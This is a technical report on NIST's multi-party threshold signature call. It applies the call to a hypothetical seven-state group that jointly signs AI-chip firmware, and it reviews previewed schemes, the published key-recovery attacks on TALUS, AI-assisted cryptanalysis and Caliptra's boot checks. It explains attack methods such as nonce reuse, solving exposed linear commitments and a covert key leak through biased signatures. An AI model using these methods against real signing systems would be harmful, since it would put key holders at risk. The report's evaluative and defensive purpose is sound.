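Many threshold schemes offer only security with abort, meaning that a cheater cannot learn the key or forge a signature but can make a session fail. The call accepts this if availability is not a critical property.

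If three of the seven states refuse to take part, the other four cannot sign under any protocol. A smaller problem is that a single cheater among the five participants can make a session abort. If two states cheat, only one of the 21 quorums excludes both, so the others might have to try up to 21 quorums to find it. With identifiable abort, each failed session exposes at least one cheater, so the others could exclude both after at most two failures. Brandão and Peralta describe identifiable abort as "of particular interest" but do not require it, so the seven states should insist on it.

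An aborted session may also leave the cheater with a valid signature. Brandão and Davidson point out that some definitions of security with abort let the attacker see the finished signature before deciding whether the honest parties receive it. A corrupt state could then install the update on its own chips while the others believe that no signature exists. The honest states did approve the file, so this is not a forgery, but they would have to treat every aborted session as a possible release.

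### How many approvals a signature proves

With a single signer, a forgery is a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. With several signers, some may approve a file while others refuse, and then it is less clear whether the group has signed it. The call therefore requires teams submitting N1 signing schemes to define the type of unforgeability their schemes achieve.

Bellare, Crites and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of definitions of unforgeability in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, and Tessaro (2026) explained it at NIST's January workshop in *Defining Unforgeability for Threshold Signatures*. Each level sets a minimum amount of honest participation, and a signature produced with less counts as a forgery. The table applies the levels to the seven states when one of them is corrupt, in which case a legitimate signature needs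 four honest approvals.

| Level | What must have happened before a signature exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least one honest state approved the file |
| 1 | Four honest states approved it, possibly in different sessions |
| 2 | Four honest states approved it in the same session |
| 3 | As level 2, and every honest state whose genuine nonce commitment was in the request took part |
| 4 | As level 2, and every honest state named in the request took part |

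A proof at level 0 is a weak guarantee for a five-of-seven arrangement because it does not rule out an attack in which the corrupt state needs only one honest approval to produce a signature that every chip accepts. A scheme with such a proof may be more secure than the proof shows, but the states would have no assurance of that. According to Tessaro, definitions at this level are widely used.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 could matter in an ordinary dispute. Suppose two honest states approve an update in March, then find a flaw in it and refuse to sign in April, when two other honest states approve it. Five states, including the corrupt one, have approved the file, but never all at the same time. Level 1 would allow a signature and level 2 would not. If four states were corrupt, levels 0, 1 and 2 would be equivalent, because a single honest approval would complete the quorum.

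Tessaro illustrates the difference between the top levels with a malicious coordinator, the party that passes messages between signers. The coordinator sends one honest signer a request that names two others and includes nonce commitments it has made up for them. The signer approves, believing that the other two are taking part. To prevent this, each signer can sign its own nonce commitments with a separate key so that the others can check them.

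A team could satisfy the call at any of these levels, as long as it says which one it reaches. Tessaro advises teams to be explicit and to prove the strongest notion they can. The seven states should require at least level 2, because their rule is that five of them must agree to a release together, not just that five have each agreed at some point.

Strong unforgeability also prevents an attacker from making a second valid signature on a file the group has already signed. In the toy signature from the first section, the powers of 2 repeat, so a response of 15 would pass the same check as the genuine 4 unless the verifier rejected responses above 10. An extra signature on approved firmware does not harm the chip, but it complicates the records. Tessaro recommends a related property, one-more unforgeability, under which an attacker cannot obtain more signatures than there were completed sessions.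 An inspector with a log of the sessions could then check the number of signatures against it.

### Whether a signer can bias the signature

N1 teams must also say whether a party that stays in the protocol to the end can influence the value of the signature. In the toy example, R was the product of the two signers' published values. If party 3 waits for party 1's value, it can try different nonces until R has the bits it wants. Fixing eight bits of R in a full-size scheme would take about 256 tries, which a computer can do almost instantly.

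The resulting signature is still valid but can carry a hidden message. Brandão and Davidson describe a compromised security module that leaks secrets through the signatures it helps make. One of the seven states might keep its share in a sealed device that outputs only its part of each signature. If the device were compromised and always published last, it could leak eight bits per firmware release, and so a 256-bit share in 32 releases.

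Some two-round protocols allow this. Protocols with an extra round can prevent it by having every party publish a hash of its value before anyone reveals theirs. An attacker willing to abort can still discard results it does not like, although this leaks information much more slowly.

### Attackers who choose their targets late

A static attacker decides which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins, while an adaptive attacker can choose while watching it run. Brandão and Peralta strongly prefer proofs against adaptive attackers but, citing the difficulty of such proofs, require only a best-effort technical argument. Under some definitions, a proof would require special encryption that lets a party plausibly explain away messages it has already sent, which may be inefficient and bring no practical benefit.

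The argument is meant to exclude schemes that fail under adaptive attack. In a classic example, which Brandão and Davidson retell, a dealer splits a key among a small random group and then announces who is in it. With 100 parties and a group of ten, there are 17 trillion possible groups, so a static attacker has almost no chance of having corrupted the right one beforehand, but an adaptive attacker can wait for the announcement and then corrupt those ten.

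The requirement is arguably too lenient. Brandão and Davidson wrote in 2022 that unforgeability should hold against adaptive attackers, and newer research suggests that the difference between static and adaptive security can matter. Bacho, Das and colleagues observe in *Glacius* that most threshold Schnorr schemes have been proved secure only against static attackers. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, describe an attack that would work efficiently if a certain search problem were easy. The abstract in NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026) adds that nobody can prove full adaptive security for FROST and several similar schemes without modifying the schemes or assuming that the problem is hard. Whether it is hard is an open question.

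In response, *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proved full adaptive security under a closely related assumption and in an idealised model of the attacker. Without that assumption and model, the proof covers about half as many corruptions, which would be two states instead of four. The difficulty that Brandão and Peralta cite is also shrinking, at least for Schnorr signatures. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) presents a three-round scheme that needs only the standard assumption behind ordinary Schnorr signatures.

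For seven states, however, the difference between static and adaptive security is small. A static attacker could guess which states an adaptive attacker would corrupt. There are only 99 possible groups of four or fewer states, including the empty one, so the static attacker could forge with at least 1/99 of the adaptive attacker's probability of success. A proof of 128-bit static security therefore implies about 121 bits of security against adaptive forgery. With 64 parties, up to 32 of them corrupt, the same argument would lose about 63 bits and be of little use.

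Full adaptive security can also make it harder to identify a cheater. Crites (2026) noted in slides for the January workshop that schemes based on one common type of assumption usually cannot identify a cheater from its part of the signature without additional proofs. For a group this small, identifying a cheater matters more than a full adaptive proof.

### Attackers who return

A mobile attacker corrupts different parties across many runs of the protocol. If it broke into a different state's signing system every two years and kept the shares, it would have five states' shares within ten years. Many chips with the same fused key would still be in use by then.

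Resharing defends against this by changing the shares without changing the key. In the 2-of-3 example from the first section, the shares 10, 2 and 5 came from the line 7 + 3x, modulo 11. The parties can add another line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x. The shares become 3, 10 and 6, while the key is still 7. An attacker who stole party 1's old share (10) and later steals party 2's new share (10) would calculate the wrong key, 10. In practice every party contributes a random line of this kind, so that nobody knows the total change. The chips need no change, because the public key stays the same.

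This works only if at least three of the seven states actually delete their old shares, because any five old shares still yield the key.

The call requires only that a team discuss how its scheme could recover from corruption, for example whether resharing is easy to add and who would have to agree to it. This is reasonable for a call that collects many kinds of scheme, because resharing happens between signings and a team can add it as a separate protocol. A firmware key that must last a decade needs resharing from the beginning. The seven states would therefore have to find a package that includes resharing code or commission the code themselves.

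### What the deployer must still provide

Submissions must analyze the security of the protocol as written. Brandão and Peralta welcome comments on the security of implementations and deployments but do not require them. They mention side channels, which are physical signals, such as a device's power use or timing, that can reveal a secret the device is computing with. An attacker who extracts one state's share this way has in effect corrupted that state, and the scheme tolerates up to four corrupted states.

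This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. If all seven states bought the same signing device, or ran the same reference code, one flaw could expose five shares at once. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover an attacker with that many shares. The states could reduce this risk by using devices and software from different suppliers, but the call does not ask teams to plan for that.

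The call also lets a team assume a network that delivers every message reliably and on time, although the team should discuss what goes wrong if the network falls short of this. Over real international links, when a state's message does not arrive, the other states cannot tell whether it is refusing to sign or someone is blocking its traffic. This weakens identifiable abort, since the protocol could identify an honest state as the cheater.

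An attacker who controls the network can also divide the honest states. With four corrupt states, each of the three honest ones would complete a different quorum, so one approved request could produce three different signatures on the same file. Brandão and Davidson suggest naming the permitted signers in each request. Another option is to raise the number of required signers, but if six of the seven had to sign, two refusals would block an update.

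Finally, the parties need to know who they are talking to. In the call's baseline model, the parties all know each other at the start and have agreed on identifiers, such as public keys for authenticating messages. Seven governments would have to exchange those keys in a way they all trust, perhaps in person. If they authenticate messages with digital signatures, one state can prove to an inspector that another sent a false value. If each pair of states shares a secret key instead, the recipient can't prove this, because it could have produced the message itself. States that expect to argue about who sabotaged a session should use signatures, with keys separate from their shares of the firmware key. Brandão and Davidson warn that careless use of the shares for authentication could help an attacker forge signatures.

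## The sixty proposals previewed in 2026

By late November 2026, NIST had not opened submissions for full packages, so governments could check only plans against these requirements. It had received 60 previews: 26 in January, 10 in July and 24 in the round that ended on 13 October. A preview contains neither a full proof nor finished code, so most of the figures below come from the teams' papers and talk abstracts, and the full packages may differ.

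### What the plans cover

| Category | January | July | Sept–Oct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: signing, NIST algorithms | 12 | 5 | 7 | 24 |
| N2: public-key encryption, NIST algorithms | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N3: ciphers and hashing, NIST algorithms | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| N4: key generation, NIST algorithms | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| S1: other signing | 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| S2: other public-key encryption | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
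| S3: other ciphers and hashing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S4: other key generation | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| S5: fully homomorphic encryption | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| S6: zero-knowledge proofs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| S7: gadgets | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

The totals add up to 91 because many plans in NIST's list cover several categories. Thirty of the 60 plans include at least one algorithm that NIST already specifies. Team sizes range from one author for TALH, a hash-based scheme, to 31 members for PQarrots, which uses isogenies (maps between elliptic curves).

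Forty plans include a signature scheme. Brandão sorted the January ones into quantum-vulnerable and post-quantum, and sorting all 40 the same way gives 19 of each. Of the other two, SplitKey covers both kinds, and Pilaf can't be classified from NIST's one-line description. Most of the post-quantum plans are in S1, where the chip would need a new verifier. Of the 24 signature plans in N1, 17 are quantum-vulnerable, six are post-quantum, and the other is SplitKey.

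| N1 algorithm | Plans | Schemes or teams |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 12 | TECLA, THE CLASH, two from Fireblocks-3MI, RedETA, SplitKey, KU, Trout++, Twig, DKLs, Octopus, Stoats |
| EdDSA and related Schnorr | 8 | Gargos, Classic Schnorr, FROST, RedETA, FaFROST, Teddy, Stoats, Axolotl |
| ML-DSA | 4 | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS, SplitKey |
| Hash-based | 2 | Haystack, TALH |
| RSA | 1 | SplitKey |
| Falcon (lattice-based) | 1 | ATMACA |

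SplitKey, the only RSA entry, is a two-party scheme in which a server helps a user sign, so it does not suit a larger group.

The patent column lists possible claims for 13 plans: six from January, three from July and four from the autumn. Five of them (Mithril, TALUS, Twig, KU and RedETA) are in N1 and make up half of the ML-DSA plans. An empty cell means only that the team has not reported a claim.

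Some Class S plans would interest governments even though no standard verifier accepts their signatures. LoTRS arranges the authorised signers in a table and proves that one person from each row approved, while hiding which one. Each row could hold one government's officials. For a table of 50 rows and 100 columns, its team reports a signature of about 35 KB that takes 789 milliseconds to produce and 250 to verify. In Coordinated MPC, from the company Dfns, a central coordinator relays all messages. According to the talk abstract on NIST's page, a malicious coordinator can do no worse than stop the protocol. The call lets teams assume a reliable network, and a component like this could help to supply one.

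### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

Like the Schnorr signer in the first section, an ML-DSA signer responds with the nonce plus the challenge times the key. In the Schnorr example, the response wrapped around at 11, so every response was equally likely whatever the key was. An ML-DSA response must stay small because the verifier checks its size, so it does not wrap around, and an extreme response can reveal the key.

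Suppose the nonce is a whole number from −10 to 10, and the challenge times the key is from −2 to 2. A response of 12 is possible only if the nonce was 10 and the product was 2, so an observer would learn the product exactly. To avoid this, the signer discards any response outside −8 to 8 and starts again with a new nonce, a technique called rejection sampling. Each response inside that range has the same probability, 1/21, for every possible product, so it reveals nothing about the product.

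In ML-DSA-65, the middle strength of ML-DSA, a response consists of 1,280 such numbers, all of which must be in range. A second check covers 1,536 numbers computed from the nonce and involves another part of the secret key, a set of small errors. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) lists parameters for ML-DSA-65 that imply about 62% of attempts pass the check on the response and 32% pass the check on the errors. A single signer therefore needs about five attempts per signature, and no one else sees the failed attempts.

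Discarding failed attempts is harder for a group. Someone has to see the combined response to check whether it is in range, and a rejected response may leak part of the key. Checking the errors is harder still, because nobody in the group knows them.

The weights from the 2-of-3 example cause another problem. One of them was 3/2, which becomes 4,190,210 modulo ML-DSA's prime, 8,380,417. When a party multiplies its small share by such a number, the result is no longer small, so the party cannot check its own part of the response by size.

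### Mithril, Quorus and TALUS

*Mithril* (Niot, 2026) avoids the weights by splitting the key with replicated secret sharing. The key is the sum of several small pieces, and several parties hold each piece. In a 2-of-3 group, each party holds two of the three pieces, so any two parties together have all three, while a single party always lacks one. The signers agree on who uses which piece, so each works with a small secret. Each can then do its rejection sampling in private and publish its part only if it passes. A final check ensures that the sum of the parts fits the ML-DSA format. The scheme comes from *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security paper.

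Mithril scales poorly, with a practical limit of about six parties. A 5-of-7 group would need 35 pieces, with 15 at each party. All signers must also pass their own checks in the same attempt. If each passed half the time, all five would pass together in only one of 32 attempts on average. Mithril does not need most parties to be honest.

*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2025) at the bank JPMorgan Chase, takes a more direct approach. The parties jointly do everything a single signer would do, including the checks, using multi-party computation, a family of techniques for calculating with shared secrets without revealing them. According to the team's January slides, *Quorus* (2026), the protocol works for any number of parties and all three strengths of ML-DSA. The finished version assumes that most of the parties are honest, though the team also supplies building blocks for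 other arrangements. Kao and Chang, who have a rival scheme, count 16 to 29 rounds of messages per signature. If each round took a tenth of a second, a signature would take at most about three seconds, which is slow for payments but hardly matters for a firmware release.

Kao and Chang try to remove the resource-intensive check on the errors. If the verifier rounds numbers to the nearest hundred and the secret errors can move a number by at most 5, then 437 always rounds to 400, but 447 is risky because it could move to 452 and round to 500. Whether a number is risky does not depend on the secret or the message, so the group can test its nonces before there is anything to sign and keep only the safe ones. In ML-DSA-65, each number is safe with a probability of 99.93%, but all 1,536 must be safe together, which happens for 31.7% of nonces. The group therefore needs about three tries per usable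 nonce.

TALUS has two versions. TALUS-TEE assembles the nonce inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Signing then takes one round, but an attacker who can read the contents of that environment can compute the whole key from a single signature. TALUS-MPC does not use a trusted execution environment and needs two rounds.

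| | Mithril | Quorus | TALUS-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Up to about six | Any | Any, but k signers need a group of at least 2k − 1 |
| Needs an honest majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online rounds, as counted by Kao and Chang | 3 per attempt | 16–29 | 2 |
| Patent declared | Yes | No | Yes |

The July abstract for TALUS gives 1.52 milliseconds of "end-to-end latency" for the sealed version with three signers out of five, and 4.09 milliseconds for the other version. In their current paper, Kao and Chang describe these figures as the time for arithmetic on one desktop computer with no network. They also measured a variant that reveals a value the current protocol keeps hidden. Signers in different countries would spend most of their time waiting for messages.

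None of the three schemes, as described, fits the seven states from the previous section, which want five signers and protection against four corrupt members. The finished version of Quorus requires an honest majority, so a group of seven can have at most three corrupt members. TALUS-MPC would need nine members for five signers, and with seven it supports at most four signers. Mithril tolerates enough corruption but appears to support at most six members. The states could drop to six members, accept four signers out of seven, or wait for a team to extend its scheme.

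### Haystack

Haystack, which John Kelsey of NIST presented in January, covers the hash-based signatures LMS and XMSS. The signer prepares a long list of random secret values and publishes a short value computed from their hashes. To sign a message, the signer reveals some of the secrets, and the message determines which ones. Each set of secrets may be used to sign only one message, because an attacker who sees two messages signed with the same set can combine the revealed values to forge a signature on a third.

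Signing only reveals secret values, so splitting it among several parties takes no difficult arithmetic. If a secret value is 1011 in binary, one party can hold 0110 and the other 1101, and adding the digits without carrying gives 1011. Preparing the public key is harder, because someone has to hash the complete secrets. Naman Kumar argued at the same workshop, in a talk on NIST's programme, that threshold signing of hash-based signatures is impossible if the protocol treats the hash function as a black box. The parties must either compute the hash jointly, which is slow, or get help.

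Kelsey had earlier developed such a method with Nathalie Lang and Stefan Lucks. In their design, a trusted dealer creates the key, gives each party a short secret from which it can derive its pieces, and publishes a correction file, typically up to a few gigabytes, that makes the pieces add up. Signing takes two exchanges between an untrusted coordinator and the parties. A coordinator that cheats or damages the file can stop a signature but cannot forge one. The method also guards against using a set of secrets twice, because several parties would have to lose track of which sets had been used at the same time. For rival governments, the weak point is the dealer, which briefly knows every signature the key will ever be able to make.

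### ECDSA and Schnorr entries

Half of the N1 plans are for ECDSA. An ECDSA signer has to multiply two secrets, the key and a value derived from the nonce, and shares are easy to add but hard to multiply. Suppose one secret is 2 + 3 and the other is 4 + 1, where party 1 holds the 2 and the 4, and party 2 holds the 3 and the 1. Each party can multiply its own pieces, which gives 8 and 3, but the full product is 25. The missing 14 is the sum of 2 × 1 and 3 × 4, and each of those products needs a piece from both parties.

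Twig, whose team was led at the July talks by Yingjie Lyu of Shandong University, computes these cross terms without back-and-forth between the parties. It uses class groups, an algebraic structure that supports encryption schemes allowing calculation on encrypted numbers. Twig signs in two rounds, with messages of 1.2 to 1.9 KiB at 128-bit security, and the parties can do most of the work before they see the file. Trout++ also takes two rounds, and its design focuses on finishing even if some signers stop responding or messages arrive late.

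KU, from Dfns, assumes an honest majority and is much faster as a result. Its preparatory data isn't tied to one key, so a company guarding millions of keys can keep one shared pool for all of them. The team reports a time of 1.3 milliseconds per item. A group with one firmware key would have little use for this.

Among the Schnorr proposals, FaFROST is the most relevant to the concerns of the previous section. It builds on FROST, which signs in two rounds, and its team claims full adaptive security and identifiable abort. Its security proof needs only one established assumption, while FROST's proof uses an additional one. The team believes FaFROST is the first two-round Schnorr scheme to combine these three properties. The protocol for finding a cheater runs only after a signing attempt fails, so honest sessions are almost as efficient as in FROST. Teddy instead aims to produce EdDSA signatures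 deterministically, as the standard requires of a single signer.

### The attacks on TALUS

Kao and Chang first posted TALUS in March 2026 and were due to present it to NIST's audience on 8 July. On 7 July the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server, received and approved a note by Guilhem Niot of PQShield, who had presented Mithril in January. The note, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026), showed that anyone who eavesdropped while the parties generated a TALUS-MPC key could recover it.

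The flaw was in the commitments that let parties check their shares. In the Schnorr example, a party published 2 to the power of its secret, which nobody can reverse at full size. TALUS parties published their secrets multiplied by ML-DSA's public matrix, which gives a list of exact linear equations. If 3x + 2y = 19 and x + 4y = 23, anyone can work out that x is 3 and y is 5. A computer can use the same school method to solve the 1,536 equations in 1,280 unknowns for ML-DSA-65. ML-DSA's real public key is safe because it adds a small secret error to every equation, which the TALUS commitments did not do.

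The same mistake in signing exposed the nonce, which let an attacker compute the key from one signature. TALUS-MPC claimed to be secure against an attacker controlling all but one of the required signers, but this attack did not require controlling any.

Niot also found a flaw in both versions, which followed from the central idea of TALUS. ML-DSA's check on the errors ensures that the verifier will round correctly, and it also hides the errors from anyone who studies the signatures. Choosing safe nonces in advance only ensures correct rounding, so each signature leaked a little about the errors. Niot estimated that a few hundred million signatures would reveal them, though better methods would probably need far fewer. Kao and Chang's later analysis confirmed this, putting the danger point for ML-DSA-65 at about 86,000 signatures.

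After the scheme was revised, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) broke the fourth version on 12 August. The attack, by Sunghyeon Jo of Georgia Tech and the firm QED Audit, exploits nonces that the group prepares in advance and that any quorum can use. For example, in a 3-of-5 group, corrupt parties A and B, who also control the coordinator, can sign one message with C and another with D using the same nonce. C and D each use their share of that nonce only once, so neither notices the reuse. The coordinator then subtracts one response from the other and gets the key. This is the nonce-reuse attack from the first section, carried out through two honest parties.

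### Whether the repair holds

In the current version, the parties keep the exact equations secret. They tie each nonce to a single quorum when they create it, and only that quorum's members receive shares of it. They must mark a nonce as used before they respond, keep that record safe from crashes and restored backups, and then erase the nonce. A group that wants to choose its signers at signing time must prepare a separate stock of nonces for every possible quorum, which means 35 stocks for a 4-of-7 group.

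Kao and Chang limit each key to about 8,000 signatures at the lowest strength of ML-DSA and 16,000 at the other two, instead of restoring the missing protection for the errors. After that, the group must create a new key. Resharing the old key doesn't help, because the leak concerns the key itself. At one firmware release a week, 16,000 signatures would last three centuries, but the group must count every signing attempt by every quorum against the same limit.

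The repair has had little independent testing. The outside analyses that Kao and Chang discuss, by Niot and Jo, concern earlier versions. Kao and Chang leave several proofs to an extended paper, including the proof that the messages reveal nothing to parties who break the rules. Their speed measurements predate the current protocol. They estimate that the best attack on the leaked information would take 2^160 operations, but this estimate rests on a model. They can prove only that this type of attack would take at least 2^58 operations for ML-DSA-65 and 2^49 for ML-DSA-87. A computer doing a billion operations a second would complete 2^49 in about a week.

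Security against insiders is the biggest gap for rival governments. Kao and Chang prove at least 112 bits of security at the signing limit against an outsider who sees only signatures. Against corrupt members of the group, they conjecture 64 bits with two signers and about 43 with three, and they know of no attack that does better. The call asks for about 128 bits. In the sealed version, their proof does not apply if all but one of the signers collude. A package with these numbers would have trouble meeting the call's requirements, though Kao and Chang have until the deadline to improve them.

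### What SIKE and Rainbow add

Researchers broke two candidates in NIST's post-quantum project in 2022. Rainbow was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens showed in February that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest parameter set in about 53 hours. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on isogenies, had just advanced to a fourth round in July when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had been in the project since 2017.

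It is encouraging that open review caught both flaws before NIST standardised either scheme, and that the same project produced ML-DSA. But the review took more than four years, even with specialists studying both designs closely. The attack on SIKE used mathematics from the 1990s that nobody had thought to apply to it.

TALUS failed much sooner, after less than four months in public, and for simpler reasons. Exact equations and reused nonces are well-known mistakes that a competent reviewer can find quickly by looking in the right place. ML-DSA itself was unaffected, but an attacker with a TALUS group's key could produce signatures that every standard verifier accepts. A protocol can be interchangeable with a well-studied algorithm without having received the same scrutiny.

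Another reason the mistakes were found quickly is that Niot works on a competing ML-DSA scheme and had good reason to read TALUS carefully. Other plans may have had no such reader. If public analysis lasts well under a year, as the delayed timetable suggests, reviewers will probably catch mistakes like those in TALUS but could easily miss one like SIKE's.

### AI models as attackers

AI models have begun to change how long such searches take. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that is a candidate in NIST's post-quantum process. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos Preview, did most of the work, while people set the direction and checked the results. It found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had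 noticed. Using that symmetry, a 96-core server recovered a key for HAWK-256, a reduced version meant as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes. The attack does not extend to other NIST signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

One of the 60 plans, Kettle, is a threshold version of HAWK. Its team presented it in the autumn, after the attack on HAWK was public. A threshold version can be no stronger than the algorithm it implements, so any weakness the attack exposed in HAWK also affects Kettle.

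On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by its unreleased models, on lattice cryptography, which ML-DSA is based on. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", and cites an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Jungco's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (2026) also reports that NIST's current standards hold. The ML-DSA plans therefore remain sound for now, though a group choosing a key for the next fifteen years should expect more such results.

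The quantum-vulnerable plans may have a more urgent problem. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses using unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, but they said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The newsletter adds that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys for ECDSA on P-256, the most common curve, in March 2027. This hints that the weaknesses involve elliptic curves, which nearly all the quantum-vulnerable signature plans use, but the companies have not published enough to confirm it.

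Earlier in the year, the models were less original than in the HAWK and lattice results. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), from July, tested them on AIMer, a post-quantum signature scheme that won a Korean competition. Researchers had recently attacked its central component. The models had to recover a secret that the signer had reused with many different public settings. Two models succeeded with about 256 settings, two with 150, and two with 25. None succeeded with 15 or fewer. All the models used an elementary method, and none rediscovered the researchers' more powerful one.

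Little has been documented about using AI to attack threshold protocols. On 19 August Jo added a statement on AI use to the note on TALUS without changing the technical content, but the public record of the change does not show what the AI did. The flaws in TALUS were much simpler than the symmetry in HAWK. A team could reasonably use a current model to attack its draft before sending it to NIST, and anyone else can do the same once NIST posts it.

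## Matching a proposal to an AI chip's firmware check

A jointly produced signature is useful only if the chip accepts it. A group of governments choosing among the previewed schemes could therefore first find out what kind of signature the chip's root of trust verifies, then look for a scheme that produces it.

### What the root of trust accepts

The Linux kernel documentation describes a 3,072-bit RSA signature for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products, is a fuller example because its whole design is public. It comes from the CHIPS Alliance, an open hardware group within the Linux Foundation. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists data-centre GPUs and accelerators among the design's intended uses. The maker of a particular accelerator can say whether it contains Caliptra, and which version.

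The boot code specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a 48-byte hash stored in the chip's fuses, while the maker's public keys are in the firmware file. The file also lists hashes of up to four ECDSA keys, and of up to four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. At boot, the chip hashes this list, compares the result with the fuses, and checks that the keys used for the signatures are on the list. Each listed key has a revocation bit in fuses. If a key leaks, burning its bit disables it, and the maker switches to the next key.

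The file carries four signatures, all of which must be valid. The chip's maker and its owner, for example a cloud company, each sign once with ECDSA on the P-384 curve and once with a post-quantum algorithm, either ML-DSA-87 or LMS, depending on the chip's fuse setting. Caliptra therefore already requires approval from both, and it checks their approvals as separate signatures.

The signatures cover only a short header. The header contains the hash of a table, and the table contains the hash of each piece of code. This saves work at boot, but a government that signs the header has approved the code only if it has recomputed those hashes from code it has examined.

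Firmware that the group approved years ago keeps its valid signatures, even if someone later finds a flaw in it. To stop an owner from reinstalling it, Caliptra's header includes a security version number, and the boot code rejects any firmware with a number lower than the one in the chip's fuses. The counter must be able to reach at least 64, so a group could raise it every quarter for at least 16 years. Because a maker can switch this protection off with another fuse, the group would have to insist that it stay on.

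Some chips also accept other keys in special states. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes another open-source root of trust, which accepts test keys on chips unlocked for testing or returned for repair. A maker with sole control of such a key could run unapproved firmware on any chip it could put into one of those states.

Finally, the group needs to know which firmware the check covers. Caliptra's boot code verifies Caliptra's own firmware. That firmware can then verify signatures on the chip's other firmware, but the chip's designer decides whether it does so and with whose keys. Joint control of Caliptra's firmware would provide little protection if the maker could still change the other firmware alone.

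### From the algorithm to a category

The call divides NIST's signature algorithms into five subcategories, N1.1 to N1.5.

| Algorithm the chip verifies | Subcategory | Sizes in the call, smallest first | Example of a verifier | Previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdDSA | N1.1 | Edwards25519, Edwards448 | None of the designs discussed here | 8, including FROST and FaFROST |
| ECDSA | N1.2 | P-256, P-384, P-521 | Caliptra (P-384), OpenTitan (P-256) | 12, including DKLs and Trout++ |
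| RSA | N1.3 | 3,072 bits, then 7,680 or more | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | SplitKey |
| ML-DSA | N1.4 | ML-DSA-44, 65, 87 | Caliptra 2.x (ML-DSA-87) | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS, SplitKey |
| Hash-based | N1.5 | SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS, in several sizes | Caliptra (LMS), OpenTitan (SLH-DSA) | Haystack, TALH |

The RSA row has the widest gap between chips and proposals. Its only preview, SplitKey, splits signing between a user and a server. Victor Shoup published a practical method for larger groups to split RSA signing in 2000, but nobody has proposed such a method to NIST in this process.

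A proposal must match the chip's firmware check in parameter size as well as algorithm. Brandão and Peralta would accept a package that covers only ECDSA on P-256 or only ML-DSA-44, but Caliptra would reject both kinds of signature. The signing mode must also match. ML-DSA has a plain mode and a pre-hash mode, and a verifier for one does not accept signatures made in the other. RSA also has two incompatible signature formats.

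For a slot in Caliptra, the seven states would need two signatures per release, an ECDSA signature (N1.2) and a post-quantum one (N1.4 or N1.5). SplitKey is the only preview that covers both kinds, so without it the states would have to run schemes from two teams. They would also need a key for each scheme. The TORTL plan covers distributed key generation for elliptic curves and lattices, so it might supply both the ECDSA and ML-DSA keys.

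The states could also split only the ML-DSA-87 key, since the chip rejects firmware that lacks either signature. If one state held the ECDSA key, it could block every release. If every state had a copy, none could block a release that way, but the arrangement would depend entirely on the threshold ML-DSA scheme. Splitting both keys would be safer, given how quickly researchers recovered keys from TALUS, because an attacker would have to break two unrelated protocols.

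### Chips already in use

Interchangeability means the chip can run its usual check on a jointly produced signature, with no new code or hardware. This is especially valuable for boot code, which nobody can change in a finished chip.

The key is the bigger obstacle. Chips already in service accept firmware signed with the maker's key. If the maker split that key among the states, the states would have to trust that it had kept no copy.

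A maker could avoid this problem by reserving one of its listed keys of each type for the group before fusing a batch of Caliptra chips. It could later burn the revocation bits of its other listed keys, so that only the group's keys would work in the maker's slot. Alternatively, the group could take the owner's slot. The chip would then require approval from both the maker and the group, but the real owner could no longer approve or reject updates. For this option, the group would also need its key hash in fuses, because the boot code checks the owner's keys against that hash only if it has been set.

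Other governments could check these settings without opening the chip. Caliptra signs measurement reports that include the maker's and owner's key hashes, whether the owner's hash is stored in fuses, and whether rollback protection is off.

Class S schemes lack most of these advantages. The maker would have to build a new verifier into the next generation of chips or put one in the first piece of replaceable firmware, which would then check everything loaded after it. But whoever signs that first piece could replace it with a version that skips the check. If the maker signed it alone, the other states might detect the change in the chip's reports, but they could not prevent it. That might be enough for an agreement that relies on catching violations, but it is weaker protection than a chip that won't run the changed firmware.

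### How long each algorithm will be acceptable

A chip fused in 2027 may still be running in 2037, so it needs a signature algorithm that will still be allowed after the dates governments have set for retiring quantum-vulnerable ones. NIST's planned 2035 ban on such signatures would rule out using most of the N1 plans on their own. The ECDSA half of Caliptra's signature pairs could remain, because each pair also includes a post-quantum signature.

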